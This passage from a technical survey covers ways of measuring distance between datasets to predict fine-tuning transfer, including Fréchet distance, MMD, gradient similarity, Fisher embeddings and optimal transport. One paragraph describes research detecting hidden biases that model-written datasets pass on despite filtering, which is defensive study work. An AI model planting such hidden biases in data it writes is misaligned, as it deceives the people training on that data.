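Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation, so the distance between two datasets with the same mean is still above zero if one varies more. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) applied the formula to BERT features to compare generated text with real text.

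The covariance of 768-dimensional vectors has 295,296 distinct entries, so a dataset of 1,000 texts gives only a rough estimate of it. The matrix square root in the Fréchet distance is also slow to compute, and *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) identifies it as the main bottleneck when testing whether the distance is statistically significant. The distance is also zero between any two distributions with the same mean and covariance, even if their shapes differ.

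Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences of any shape. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it with a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random texts from one dataset, y and y′ are random texts from the other, and E is the average. MMD is therefore large when texts are more similar to others from their own dataset than to texts from the other one. A common choice for k is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar.

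With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a dot-product kernel, MMD is the Euclidean distance between their means, so it doesn't reflect any other difference. A squared dot-product kernel can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance but different tails.

MMD takes more computation than comparing averages because it compares texts pair by pair. Two datasets of 10,000 texts each need about 200 million kernel values. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster estimate, whose computation time is proportional to the number of texts, but it is less precise on the same sample. Kashyap and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 sentences and averaged over three runs.

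The choice of kernel also affects how well MMD predicts transfer. Kashyap and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost when they trained it on one kind of text and tested it on another. For recognising names, the loss correlated at 0.22 with MMD under a Gaussian kernel and at 0.50 under a rational quadratic kernel, which decays more slowly with distance. For tagging parts of speech, the Gaussian kernel gave the higher correlation, 0.40 compared with 0.25. Dai, Raffiee and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Transferability in Retrieval Tasks* that MMD values from different kernels are not on the same scale. They reduce the number of embedding dimensions before computing MMD, to remove redundant information.

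A classifier offers another way to compare whole distributions. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the examples of one dataset 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part, and measure its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = correctly classified test examples / all test examples

If two datasets have the same distribution and equal size, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart should be close to 50%. With 1,000 test examples, its accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only about 5% of the time. Proxy A-distance rescales the classifier's error rate ε to 2(1 − 2ε), which runs from 0 for indistinguishable datasets to 2 for perfectly separable ones.

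When a classifier is trained to tell two datasets apart, its confidence on individual examples shows where they differ, which can reveal that it relies on something trivial such as a template. But template differences alone can bring accuracy close to 100% for every pair of datasets, in which case accuracy can't rank the source datasets.

Kashyap and colleagues tested how well distance measures predict drops in accuracy. The correlation between proxy A-distance and the drop was 0.43 to 0.54 across three tasks, while for cosine distance it was 0.22 on one task and almost zero on the other two. Comparing word frequencies, which requires no embeddings, did about as well as proxy A-distance on two tasks and better on the third (0.41, 0.48 and 0.71). The experiments used DistilBERT, a small 2019 model, and covered changes in text within a single task, so they don't establish how well these measures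 select sources for a different task.

### What the embeddings capture and miss

Embeddings of the inputs reflect topic, genre and format, so film reviews are embedded differently from news reports, and questions differently from statements. The embeddings do not encode which answer goes with which input, and that mapping often determines transfer.

The two datasets with swapped labels both contain the inputs −1 and +1, so any model gives them the same hidden states at every layer. The distance between their averages and the MMD are both 0, the smallest possible value, but the transfer gain between them in a direct test is −1.

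Including the answers in the embeddings helps only if the distance measure keeps enough information. Suppose two datasets contain the same inputs, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. Attaching the label as a second coordinate turns the first dataset into (−1, 0) and (+1, 1), and the second into (−1, 1) and (+1, 0). Both still have the average (0, 0.5), so a measure that compares only averages gives a distance of zero.

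| Measure | What it keeps | Inputs only | Inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between averages | Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fréchet distance | Mean and covariance | 0 | 1 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | Whole distribution | 0 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | Differences along one direction | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a flexible classifier | Any difference it can learn | 50% | 100% |

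The Fréchet distance is positive because the label rises with the input in one dataset and falls with it in the other. The linear classifier fails because no straight line separates the two datasets.

In a language model, the hidden state of an answer token depends on the question before it, so even the average hidden state could differ between the two datasets. *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances* (2021) embeds each message together with its reply before computing a Fréchet distance. But a positive distance doesn't show that two tasks conflict, because replacing the labels 0 and 1 with "no" and "yes" would also shift a dataset's embeddings without changing the underlying task.

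Real fine-tuning runs also show that a dataset closer in subject can transfer less. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Training on Magicoder, a code dataset, raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 9.40 points, while training on Goat, an arithmetic dataset, raised it by 3.64. Goat is closer to GSM8K in subject, but its answers are much shorter, and Magicoder's are nearer in length to GSM8K's worked solutions.

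They also raised the share of negative reviews in Flipkart, a set of product reviews, from about 20% to 50%. The model trained on the original version scored 77.15% on IMDB film reviews, and the one trained on the balanced version scored 57.80%. Both versions contain the same kind of text, so an embedding of the reviews would probably place them close together.

*GradientSpace* (2025) tested more directly whether similar inputs lead to similar training updates. For 500 pairs of sentences, it used Llama 2 7B to compute the cosine similarity between their input embeddings and between their LoRA gradients. The two similarities correlated poorly, so sentences with similar embeddings would often change the model in different ways.

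A recent variant embeds only the answers and subtracts what an ordinary model would have answered. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets written by models with a hidden bias, such as a fondness for the UK, after a filter had removed every explicit mention of it. For each prompt q with answer a, they take the Sentence-BERT vector φ(a), subtract the average vector φ(r) of clean reference answers r to the same prompt, and average the differences over the dataset:

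Φ(D) = average over (q, a) of [φ(a) − average φ(r)]

The subtraction removes much of what the prompts determine and leaves what is unusual about the answers. They then looked for the topics whose vectors were closest to Φ(D). Some topics were close to every dataset, so they also centred the similarities by subtracting each topic's average across a set of reference datasets. When the reference answers came from a clean copy of the model that generated the data, centring raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect identification, 0 for chance) from 0.52 to 0.83. When the generating model was unknown, centring lowered it from 0.46 to 0.37.

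Phrases too subtle to notice in any one answer can therefore produce a clear signal in the average. But the average reflects only which subjects the answers lean towards. Jürß and Liò note that a dataset arguing against something may look much like one arguing for it. Other researchers add a dataset's mean hidden state to a model's computation to forecast how the model will behave after training on that dataset.

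### Embedding Space Maps

The distances so far use representations of the texts from a pretrained model that has not yet trained on the source. Fine-tuning changes these representations, and the change may indicate whether the source will help. *Less is More* (Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik, 2024) introduces Embedding Space Maps, which approximate this change with little computation.

To build a map for one source, they fine-tune a base model f₀ on it, which gives a new model f_S. They run the source's texts through both models and train a single linear layer φ to turn the base model's vector for each text into the fine-tuned model's vector:

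φ_S(f₀(x)) ≈ f_S(x)

For BERT, the map has fewer than 600,000 parameters, about half a percent as many as the model itself. A linear map reproduces some of the effect of fine-tuning but can't reproduce all of it. In a plot of texts from SNLI, an entailment dataset, the mapped vectors grouped by label, though less clearly than the fine-tuned model's vectors.

To rank sources for a new target, the researcher runs the target's texts through the base model once and applies each source's map to the resulting vectors. The researcher then scores each source's mapped vectors against the target's labels using LogME, an existing measure of how well a simple linear model can predict labels from a set of vectors. Unlike TextEmb, this method uses the target's labels, and its score from one dataset to another can differ from its score in the reverse direction.

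Schulte and colleagues found that ranking with maps took 423 milliseconds and about 2 MB of storage, while LogME on the real fine-tuned models took 4,501 milliseconds and 639 MB but ranked more accurately. TextEmb took 0.01 milliseconds and 0.01 MB. These figures exclude building the maps, which requires a fine-tuning run on every source. Each map works only with the base model it was built for, so the savings depend on someone publishing maps for others to reuse.

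Using the target's labels doesn't solve the swapped-label problem. A map trained on the source would probably move the vectors for −1 and +1 apart. LogME fits a new linear model to the target's labels, and reversed labels are just as easy to fit. The source would therefore score highly, although it brings no gain in a direct test, in source-then-target training or in joint training.

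## Distances computed from gradients

Unlike embeddings of the inputs, gradients depend on the answers as well as the inputs, because the loss compares the model's answer with the dataset's. They are also more directly relevant to predicting transfer and interference, since they describe how training on a dataset would change the model.

### The effect of one small step

Suppose a developer changes a model's parameters from θ to θ + Δ. If Δ is small, the change in the target loss is roughly each parameter's slope times its movement, added up over all parameters:

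L_T(θ + Δ) ≈ L_T(θ) + g_T · Δ

A step of plain gradient descent on the source moves the parameters by Δ = −ηg_S. Substituting this gives the one-step rule introduced earlier, which underlies most gradient-based measures:

L_T(θ − ηg_S) − L_T(θ) ≈ −η(g_S · g_T)

The approximation drops a term proportional to η², which is negligible for small steps. Garima, Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on a small network that recognises handwritten digits in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change, and the two correlated at 0.978.

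The two datasets with swapped labels illustrate the rule. A logistic model with parameters w and b gives the probability that the label is 1 as p = 1/(1 + e^−(wx + b)). For an example with input x and label y, the gradient is (p − y) × (x, 1), the model's error times the input. If w and b start at zero, p is 0.5 for every input.

| Input | Source label | Source gradient | Target label | Target gradient |
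|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| +1 | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean | | (−0.5, 0) | | (0.5, 0) |

The mean gradients have a dot product of −0.25 and a cosine of −1, the strongest possible conflict. One step of size 1 on the source moves w from 0 to 0.5. The source loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, and the target loss rises from 0.693 to 0.974, compared with the 0.943 predicted by the first-order formula. With a step of 0.1, the formula is almost exact, predicting a target loss of 0.7181 when the actual loss is 0.7185.

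*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gradient of a language model's output layer for one token as the error in the predicted probabilities times the token's hidden state. This gradient is therefore an embedding weighted by the model's error, so opposite labels can produce opposite gradients even when the hidden states are identical.

### Dot product or cosine, averages or single examples

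The dot product of the source and target gradients predicts how much a small step on the source will change the target loss. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it depends only on their directions. If the target gradient is (1, 0), source A's gradient is (0.1, 0) and source B's is (3, 4), then A has the higher cosine, 1 compared with 0.6. But at the same learning rate, a small step on B lowers the target loss about 30 times as much. A dataset that the model already fits well can have a small gradient like A's, because the model's errors on it are small.

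The dot product can also mislead because a gradient's length may reflect something irrelevant. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, found that examples with long answers tend to have shorter gradients, because an example's gradient is an average over its answer's tokens. Choosing training data by dot product therefore favoured short answers and produced markedly worse models, so they switched to the cosine. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that the dot product also inflates the scores of outliers with very large gradients.

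Whether researchers average before or after comparing gradients also affects cosine similarity, but not the dot product. The dot product of two mean gradients equals the average dot product over all pairs of examples. In the swapped-label datasets, the four pairwise dot products are −0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which average to −0.25. The four pairwise cosines average −0.5, but the cosine of the mean gradients is −1.

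A mean gradient can hide differences within a source dataset. If half of the source helps the target and the other half harms it equally, the mean gradient predicts no effect, even though a developer could train on the helpful half alone.

Gradients, like embeddings, share a common component. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of random batches from one pool of training data can have a high cosine similarity because they share the pool's mean gradient, and they subtract that mean before comparing batches. For a fixed target, subtracting the same vector from every source gradient changes all the dot products by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of sources by dot product unchanged, but it can change the ranking by cosine similarity.

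### What Adam changes

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It moves each parameter by about −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. On the first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so every parameter moves by η.

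Training with Adam can reverse the transfer that a gradient dot product predicts. If the source gradient is (4, −0.1) and the target gradient is (1, 10), their dot product is 3, so a small step of plain gradient descent on the source with learning rate η lowers the target loss by about 3η. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the source gradient, (1, −1), whose dot product with the target gradient is −9, so the target loss rises by about 9η.

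Adam also breaks the symmetry of the dot product. In the same example, Adam's first step on the target uses the signs (1, 1). This step lowers the source loss by 3.9η, even though training on the source harms the target. A measure that compares the source's Adam update with the target's raw gradient can therefore change when the two datasets are swapped, as measured transfer does.

Partway through a training run, m and v also depend on earlier batches. The effect of training on a source dataset therefore depends on what the model trained on just before it, so it can't be computed from the two datasets alone.

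### TracIn: adding up the steps

Garima and colleagues extended the one-step rule to a whole training run in a method called TracIn. In its ideal form, a training example's influence on a test example is the total drop in the test example's loss over all the steps that used the training example. The influences of all training examples then add up exactly to the total drop in that loss during the run.

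Computing this would require replaying the run, so they use a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i

Here z is a training example, z′ is a test example and ηᵢ is the step size at checkpoint i. A positive score means that training on z should lower the loss on z′. For an example the model never trained on, the score estimates the effect that training on it at each checkpoint would have had, so it can be used to compare a candidate source with a target.

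*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* describes extending the score to whole datasets by summing it over every pair of source and target examples. The sum grows with the number of source examples, so part of its predictive success could come from dataset size alone. Dividing by the number of pairs removes this effect.

The assumptions behind TracIn rarely hold exactly. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version unrealistic because it assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

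### Fisher embeddings

A Fisher embedding records how sensitive a task's loss is to each parameter, without recording which way the parameter should move. It comes from the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over a dataset, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the label. That matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers keep only its diagonal:

Fᵢ = average of gᵢ² over the dataset

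*Task2Vec* (2019) introduced the idea for image tasks. It uses one image-recognition network, retrains only the final classifier on each task, and then computes the Fisher values of the network's weights to form the task's embedding. Because every task uses the same network, the same position in any two embeddings refers to the same weight.

*Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning* (2022) describes the distance used with these embeddings. Each embedding is divided, entry by entry, by the sum of the two embeddings, and the distance is the cosine distance between the results. The division stops a few large entries from dominating. For example, the embeddings (100, 1) and (100, 9) have a cosine similarity of 0.997. After the division they become (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9), whose cosine similarity is 0.65.

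Vu and colleagues adapted the method to BERT and called it TaskEmb. They fine-tuned BERT on each task, then computed the Fisher values using the dataset's own labels. Embeddings from the fine-tuned models tracked transfer better when data was scarce, although embeddings from a single frozen model should in theory be easier to compare. The team computed separate embeddings for different parts of BERT, ranked the sources by cosine similarity for each part, and combined the rankings by summing 1/(60 + rank) for each source.

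TaskEmb captures some similarity that a text embedding misses. It placed two part-of-speech datasets near each other even though their texts came from different sources, while TextEmb mostly grouped datasets by source.

Fisher embeddings cannot detect conflict, however, because squaring the gradients removes their signs. In the swapped-label datasets, every entry of every example's gradient is 0.5 or −0.5, so both Fisher embeddings are (0.25, 0.25). Their similarity is 1, although the cosine of the mean gradients is −1. Fine-tuning a model on each dataset first doesn't help, because one model learns a positive w and the other an equally large negative w. Their errors have the same size, so the squares still match.

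Fisher values are never negative, so the cosine of two Fisher embeddings lies between 0 and 1. A high value means that both tasks are sensitive to the same parameters, but such tasks may help or harm each other. The sign of the dot product between the two tasks' gradients separates these cases for a single gradient step, though whether it also predicts measured harm is an empirical question.

### Making gradients affordable

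A full gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 32 GB. To compare two datasets by their mean gradients, a developer needs only one vector per dataset and can accumulate it while passing through the data. Scoring examples individually is much harder, because a million stored gradients would take 32 petabytes.

Random projection shortens gradient vectors by multiplying each one by the same random matrix. Dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the full gradients. With k numbers per gradient, the typical error in a cosine near zero is about 1/√k, or 0.011 for k = 8,192. This is accurate enough to distinguish strong alignment from none, but not a cosine of 0.01 from 0.

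The projection matrix can itself be too large to use. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that reducing an 8-billion-parameter gradient to about 4,000 numbers would need a 128 TB matrix. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal from later layers. Their method, LoGRA, projects each vector separately before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient, and its projection matrices take about 1 GB.

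*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients further. After projection, one layer's gradient might be a 32 by 32 matrix, which has 1,024 numbers. LoRIF approximates it as the outer product of two vectors, u and v, which have only 64 numbers between them. The dot product of two compressed gradients is then (u · u′)(v · v′), where u′ and v′ are the second gradient's vectors, so it can be computed without rebuilding the matrices.

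Li and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score to test how much accuracy this compression loses. To compute it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's outputs by adding up the attribution scores of its training examples, and take the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. On GPT-2 small, LoGRA scored 0.214 with 144 GiB of storage, and LoRIF scored 0.207 with 17 GiB. LoRIF can also use the saved space for larger projections, which improved its results more than storing each gradient exactly did.

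A third way to reduce computation is to use only some of the layers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compute gradients only for a model's last four blocks of layers, so the backward pass can stop early. Together with LoRIF's compression, this let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight GPUs to filter out those that might weaken a model's safety. Zhang and colleagues use only the output layer, which requires no backward pass. For a pool of about 197,000 examples, they estimate that this cuts the time on one GPU from 56 hours to 3. The number of layers needed varies with the model and the use.

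### Selecting data that resembles a target

Researchers have mostly used these tools to pick training examples for a target task from a large mixed pool. LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, is the standard example, and needs only a few examples of the target task. It works in four steps:

1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each one.
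2. At each checkpoint, compute every pool example's Adam update for the LoRA parameters and project it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute the average gradient of the target examples at the same checkpoints, and score each pool example by its cosine with that average, weighted by the learning rate and added up over the checkpoints.
4. Train on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

If the target has several subtasks, such as different languages, each pool example's score is its best score on any of them. Computing the gradients for a pool of about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one GPU, and storing them took 17.7 GB. Scoring the pool against a new target then took less than a minute.

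The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on MMLU (knowledge questions), TydiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems).

| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Best 5% by word overlap | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Best 5% by hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| Best 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

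LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points and beat both similarity measures that need less compute, but training on the whole pool did better on two of the three tasks. The chosen examples suggest why LESS beat the other measures. For a question in Bengali, the measures based on word overlap and hidden states picked Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example that also required answering a question from a passage.

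In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance from a target predicts loss on it after training. They sorted a pool of examples into ten bands by distance from the target, trained Llama 2 7B separately on 500 examples from each band, and measured the loss on the target examples. When distances were computed from LESS's gradients, greater distance was reliably associated with higher loss on all five targets. Distances computed from hidden states or a separate sentence encoder correlated weakly or inconsistently with the loss.

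Gradient similarity was less closely linked to task performance than to loss. Models trained on the closest band of data chosen by the sentence encoder outperformed those trained on the closest band chosen by gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. With a different pool, representations that required less compute matched or beat gradients on the downstream tests. Gradient similarity estimates a change in loss, so it can predict loss well without predicting the transfer gain. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers after instruction tuning.

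Selecting the most similar data can work worse than selecting at random. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, mixed 5,000 problems from the GSM8K maths set with 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, then chose the 1,000 examples closest to GSM8K. All 1,000 were GSM8K problems, mostly with short prompts. A model trained on them solved 26.3% of the test problems, compared with 38.9% after random selection. When they used the same scores but set quotas for source and prompt length, accuracy rose to 55.3%.

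This is partly because the scores treat examples as independent. Xia and colleagues point out that two copies of an example get equally high scores, although the second copy adds little. The same could happen with whole datasets, so the source with the closest mean gradient is not necessarily the best one to train on.

*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) addresses a related imbalance when the target covers several skills, by normalising the scores within each group of tasks. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use no target and favour examples whose gradients have a typical size for the pool. Their method beat LESS on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, in all nine combinations of three models with medical, legal and financial data. This suggests that gradients are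 useful partly because they help find good training examples, regardless of the target. But each pool came from the same field as its test, so matching examples to a target could help less than it would with a mixed pool.

### Where the first-order rule breaks down

A full training run can have the opposite effect to the one the first-order rule predicts. For example, a model might have a single parameter θ that starts at 0, a source loss of ½(θ − 3)² and a target loss of ½(θ − 1)². The gradients are −3 and −1, so the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 1, and both predict that training on the source will lower the target loss. The target loss does fall at first, from 0.5 to 0 as θ reaches 1. But training continues towards the source's optimum at θ = 3, where the target loss is 2, four times its starting value.

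The first-order rule leaves out curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. For the full move from 0 to 3, the rule predicts that the target loss will change by −3. The second-order term adds ½ × 3² = 4.5, which gives the correct change of +1.5. In a language model, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian, H) has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to compute in full.

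Even when the first-order prediction has the right sign, its size becomes less accurate over many steps. In the swapped-label example, ten steps of size 1 on the source raise the target loss to 2.36, while multiplying the predicted one-step change by ten gives a loss of 3.19. The source gradient shrinks as the model learns the source, so later steps move the parameters less.

Influence functions also account for the curvature of the training loss. They score a pair of examples as g_T · H⁻¹g_S, where H is the Hessian of that loss, to estimate how a trained model would change without one of its training examples. LoGRA and LoRIF approximate this score. On GPT-2 small, the linear datamodeling score was 0.058 for the plain gradient dot product, 0.312 for LoGRA and 0.343 for LoRIF. The best method, EK-FAC, scored 0.394 but took 20 hours, while the others took a few minutes.

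Curvature mattered less in a one-step test on OLMo-3-7B. Li and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the examples that each method ranked highest and measured the increase in a given answer's probability, which was 0.41% for the plain dot product and 0.55% for LoGRA. The theory would suggest this contrast with the GPT-2 results, since the first-order rule is most accurate over a single step, but the two tests also used different models. Reddy and colleagues leave out the curvature correction because they need only a ranking. The GPT-2 results suggest that this can damage rankings too, because the linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation.

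Another problem is that gradients can become outdated as the model trains. Su and colleagues computed gradients for a pool of examples after 80 training steps and reused them at step 120. The overall ranking barely changed, with Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but the old gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples that belonged in the top tenth. In one longer run, the overlap in the top tenth fell from 86% after 40 steps to 69% after 240. Gradients from step 40 became outdated faster than gradients from step 80, so the early part of training is the least stable. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a method that updates the selection during training because initial scores become less correlated with the actual reduction in loss.

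The obvious place to compute gradients for a dataset distance is the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues tried selecting data this way with Llama 2 7B. Averaged over the three tasks, the selected data gave a score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for LESS with its warm-up run. Without a warm-up, however, they had no Adam statistics and used raw gradients instead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

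Zhang and colleagues got better results from an unmodified pretrained model. Across four models and five tasks, their output-layer method came within 1.3 points of LESS on average. The two methods agreed only moderately on individual examples (median Spearman correlation 0.52) and selected almost entirely different data, but their batches pushed the model in similar directions. After centring, the median cosine between the batches' full gradients was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for batches chosen by hidden states and 0.53 for different batches chosen by LESS. Dataset distances also compare averages, so errors on single examples may matter less for them.

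Gradients computed at the starting point can also be informative partly because much of the drop in target loss happens early. In the same experiments, the model achieved a median of more than 80% of its largest drop within the first 10 of 80 updates, while it was still close to the point where Zhang and colleagues had computed the gradients. Those runs made two passes over 5,000 selected examples. Fine-tuning on a much larger source takes the model further from its starting point, which makes the initial gradients less informative about where it ends up.

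## Distances computed by optimal transport

Gradient-based measures need a model and become outdated as it trains, whereas optimal transport needs only a way to measure the distance between two examples. It treats each dataset as a pile of mass and finds the way to move one pile onto the other that minimizes the total distance the mass moves.

### Moving one dataset onto another

Suppose one dataset has examples at 0 and 10 on a line, another has examples at 4 and 6, and each example holds half of its dataset's mass. The Wasserstein distance is based on the way of moving one dataset's mass onto the other's that minimizes the sum of mass times squared distance moved. Moving 0 to 4 and 10 to 6 gives ½ × 16 + ½ × 16 = 16, while moving 0 to 6 and 10 to 4 gives 36. The minimum is 16, and the Wasserstein distance is its square root, 4. The distance between the datasets' averages is 0, since both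 averages are 5.

For larger datasets, a transport plan π gives the mass πᵢⱼ that moves from example i of dataset A to example j of dataset B:

W₂(A, B)² = min over π of Σ πᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − x′ⱼ‖²

The plan must move all of A's mass and give each example in B exactly its share. The datasets can have different sizes, because a plan can split one example's mass between several examples in B. The 2 in W₂ refers to the squared distances, and W₁ uses unsquared distances.

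Two common alternatives, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergences, compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same item, but don't account for how far apart different items are. For example, if one dataset has all its examples at 0 and another has all its examples at 1, their JS divergence is ln 2 and their Wasserstein distance is 1. Moving the second dataset to 100 leaves the JS divergence unchanged but increases the Wasserstein distance to 100.

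### How OTDD compares labels

Moving the inputs alone ignores the labels. Including them requires a distance between labels, which is hard to define when one dataset has the labels "sport" and "business" and the other has "positive" and "negative". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi represent each label by the group of inputs that carry it. The distance between two labels is then the Wasserstein distance between their groups, so moving an example (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs

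d² = ‖x − x′‖² + W₂(G_y, G_y′)²

where G_y is the group of inputs with label y. OTDD uses the cheapest plan under this cost:

OTDD(A, B)² = min over π of Σ πᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ²

For example, two datasets might both contain the inputs 0, 1, 10 and 11, with the first labeling them "small" or "large" and the second labeling them "even" or "odd". The ordinary Wasserstein distance is 0 because the inputs match exactly, but the labels group them differently. The squared Wasserstein distance from "small" {0, 1} to "even" {0, 10} is (0 + 81)/2 = 40.5, and from "small" to "odd" {1, 11} it is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. By symmetry, the squared distance from "large" is 50.5 to "even" and 40.5 to "odd". The optimal plan leaves every input in place, so only the label distances contribute. Their squares average 45.5, and the OTDD is the square root of that, about 6.7.

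### Approximations and running time

An exact solver takes time proportional to n³ log n for n examples, so doubling the datasets makes it more than eight times slower. OTDD also requires solving a smaller transport problem for every pair of labels. Comparing DBPedia, which has 14 topics, with Yahoo Answers, which has 10, adds 140 problems. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi solve each one once and store the answers.

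OTDD also has a Gaussian approximation, which keeps only each label group's mean and covariance. The Fréchet formula then gives the squared distance between two groups, so distances between labels need no solver. The approximate OTDD is never larger than the exact OTDD, and equals it if the groups are Gaussian. On samples of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it came very close to the exact value, especially for larger samples. It may be less reliable for text embeddings, whose covariances are hard to estimate from small groups.

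Entropy regularisation makes the transport problem faster to solve. It adds a penalty, with strength ε, that is larger the further the plan is from spreading each example's mass evenly over the other dataset. The Sinkhorn algorithm then finds the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix with entries exp(−cost/ε).

A larger ε makes the computation faster but spreads each example's mass more widely. If a dataset with examples at −1 and +1 is compared with itself and ε is 4, the regularised plan sends about 27% of the mass to the wrong point, at an average cost of 1.08 instead of 0. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each dataset's regularised cost to itself.

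Both approximations still compare every example in one dataset with every example in the other. For two datasets of 30,000 examples each, that is 900 million costs, which take about 3.6 GB of memory in single precision.

### Sliced versions

Optimal transport is easy to compute on a line, because the optimal plan pairs the examples in sorted order. Sliced methods therefore project each dataset onto many random lines and average the distances. Slicing OTDD is harder because it also requires turning each label, which OTDD represents as a group of inputs, into a single number.

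*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* introduced the sliced version, s-OTDD, which works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction and project every input onto it, which gives one number t per input.
2. For each label, average t^λ/λ! over the label's group for several randomly chosen powers λ. These averages are called moments.
3. Add up each example's own projection and its label's moments, using random weights, so that the example becomes one number.
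4. Sort the numbers for each dataset and compute the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between them.
5. Repeat with new random choices and average.

With L repetitions and d-dimensional inputs, the running time is proportional to L(n log n + dn), regardless of the number of classes. The random error is proportional to 1/√L, so quadrupling the repetitions halves it. A developer comparing one target with many sources can store and reuse each dataset's sorted projections. In the team's timing tests, the competing methods ran out of memory at around 30,000 examples, while s-OTDD ran on the full datasets.

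High powers cause numerical problems because t^λ grows very quickly. Piening and Beinert (2025), in *Slicing Wasserstein over Wasserstein via Functional Optimal Transport*, note that this limits s-OTDD to the first few moments, originally five. They avoid high powers by sorting each group's projected values and averaging them with weights from a random smooth curve. Over 100 random splits of each of three image datasets, their distance followed OTDD more closely than s-OTDD did. For this test they compared only the label groups, leaving out the distance between individual inputs. A closer match to OTDD helps predict transfer only to the extent that OTDD itself predicts it.

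### Why swapped labels have a distance of zero

The OTDD between the two datasets with swapped labels is 0. The input −1 has the label 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the second, but the group for each of these labels is {−1}. Matching −1 to −1 therefore gives an input distance and a label distance of 0, and the same is true of +1. The Gaussian and sliced versions also give 0 because they represent labels in the same way.

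This is consistent with the proof that OTDD is a metric. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi prove it for pairs of an input and a label group, so two datasets that differ only in their label names count as the same dataset.

Ignoring label names is reasonable for a classifier that gets a new output layer for each task. The new layer has to learn which output stands for which class anyway, and features that separate −1 from +1 are useful under either labelling. But a language model answers in words and uses the same output layer for every task. If training teaches it to answer "yes" where the target needs "no", the transfer gain in a direct test is −1, even though OTDD predicts the best possible match.

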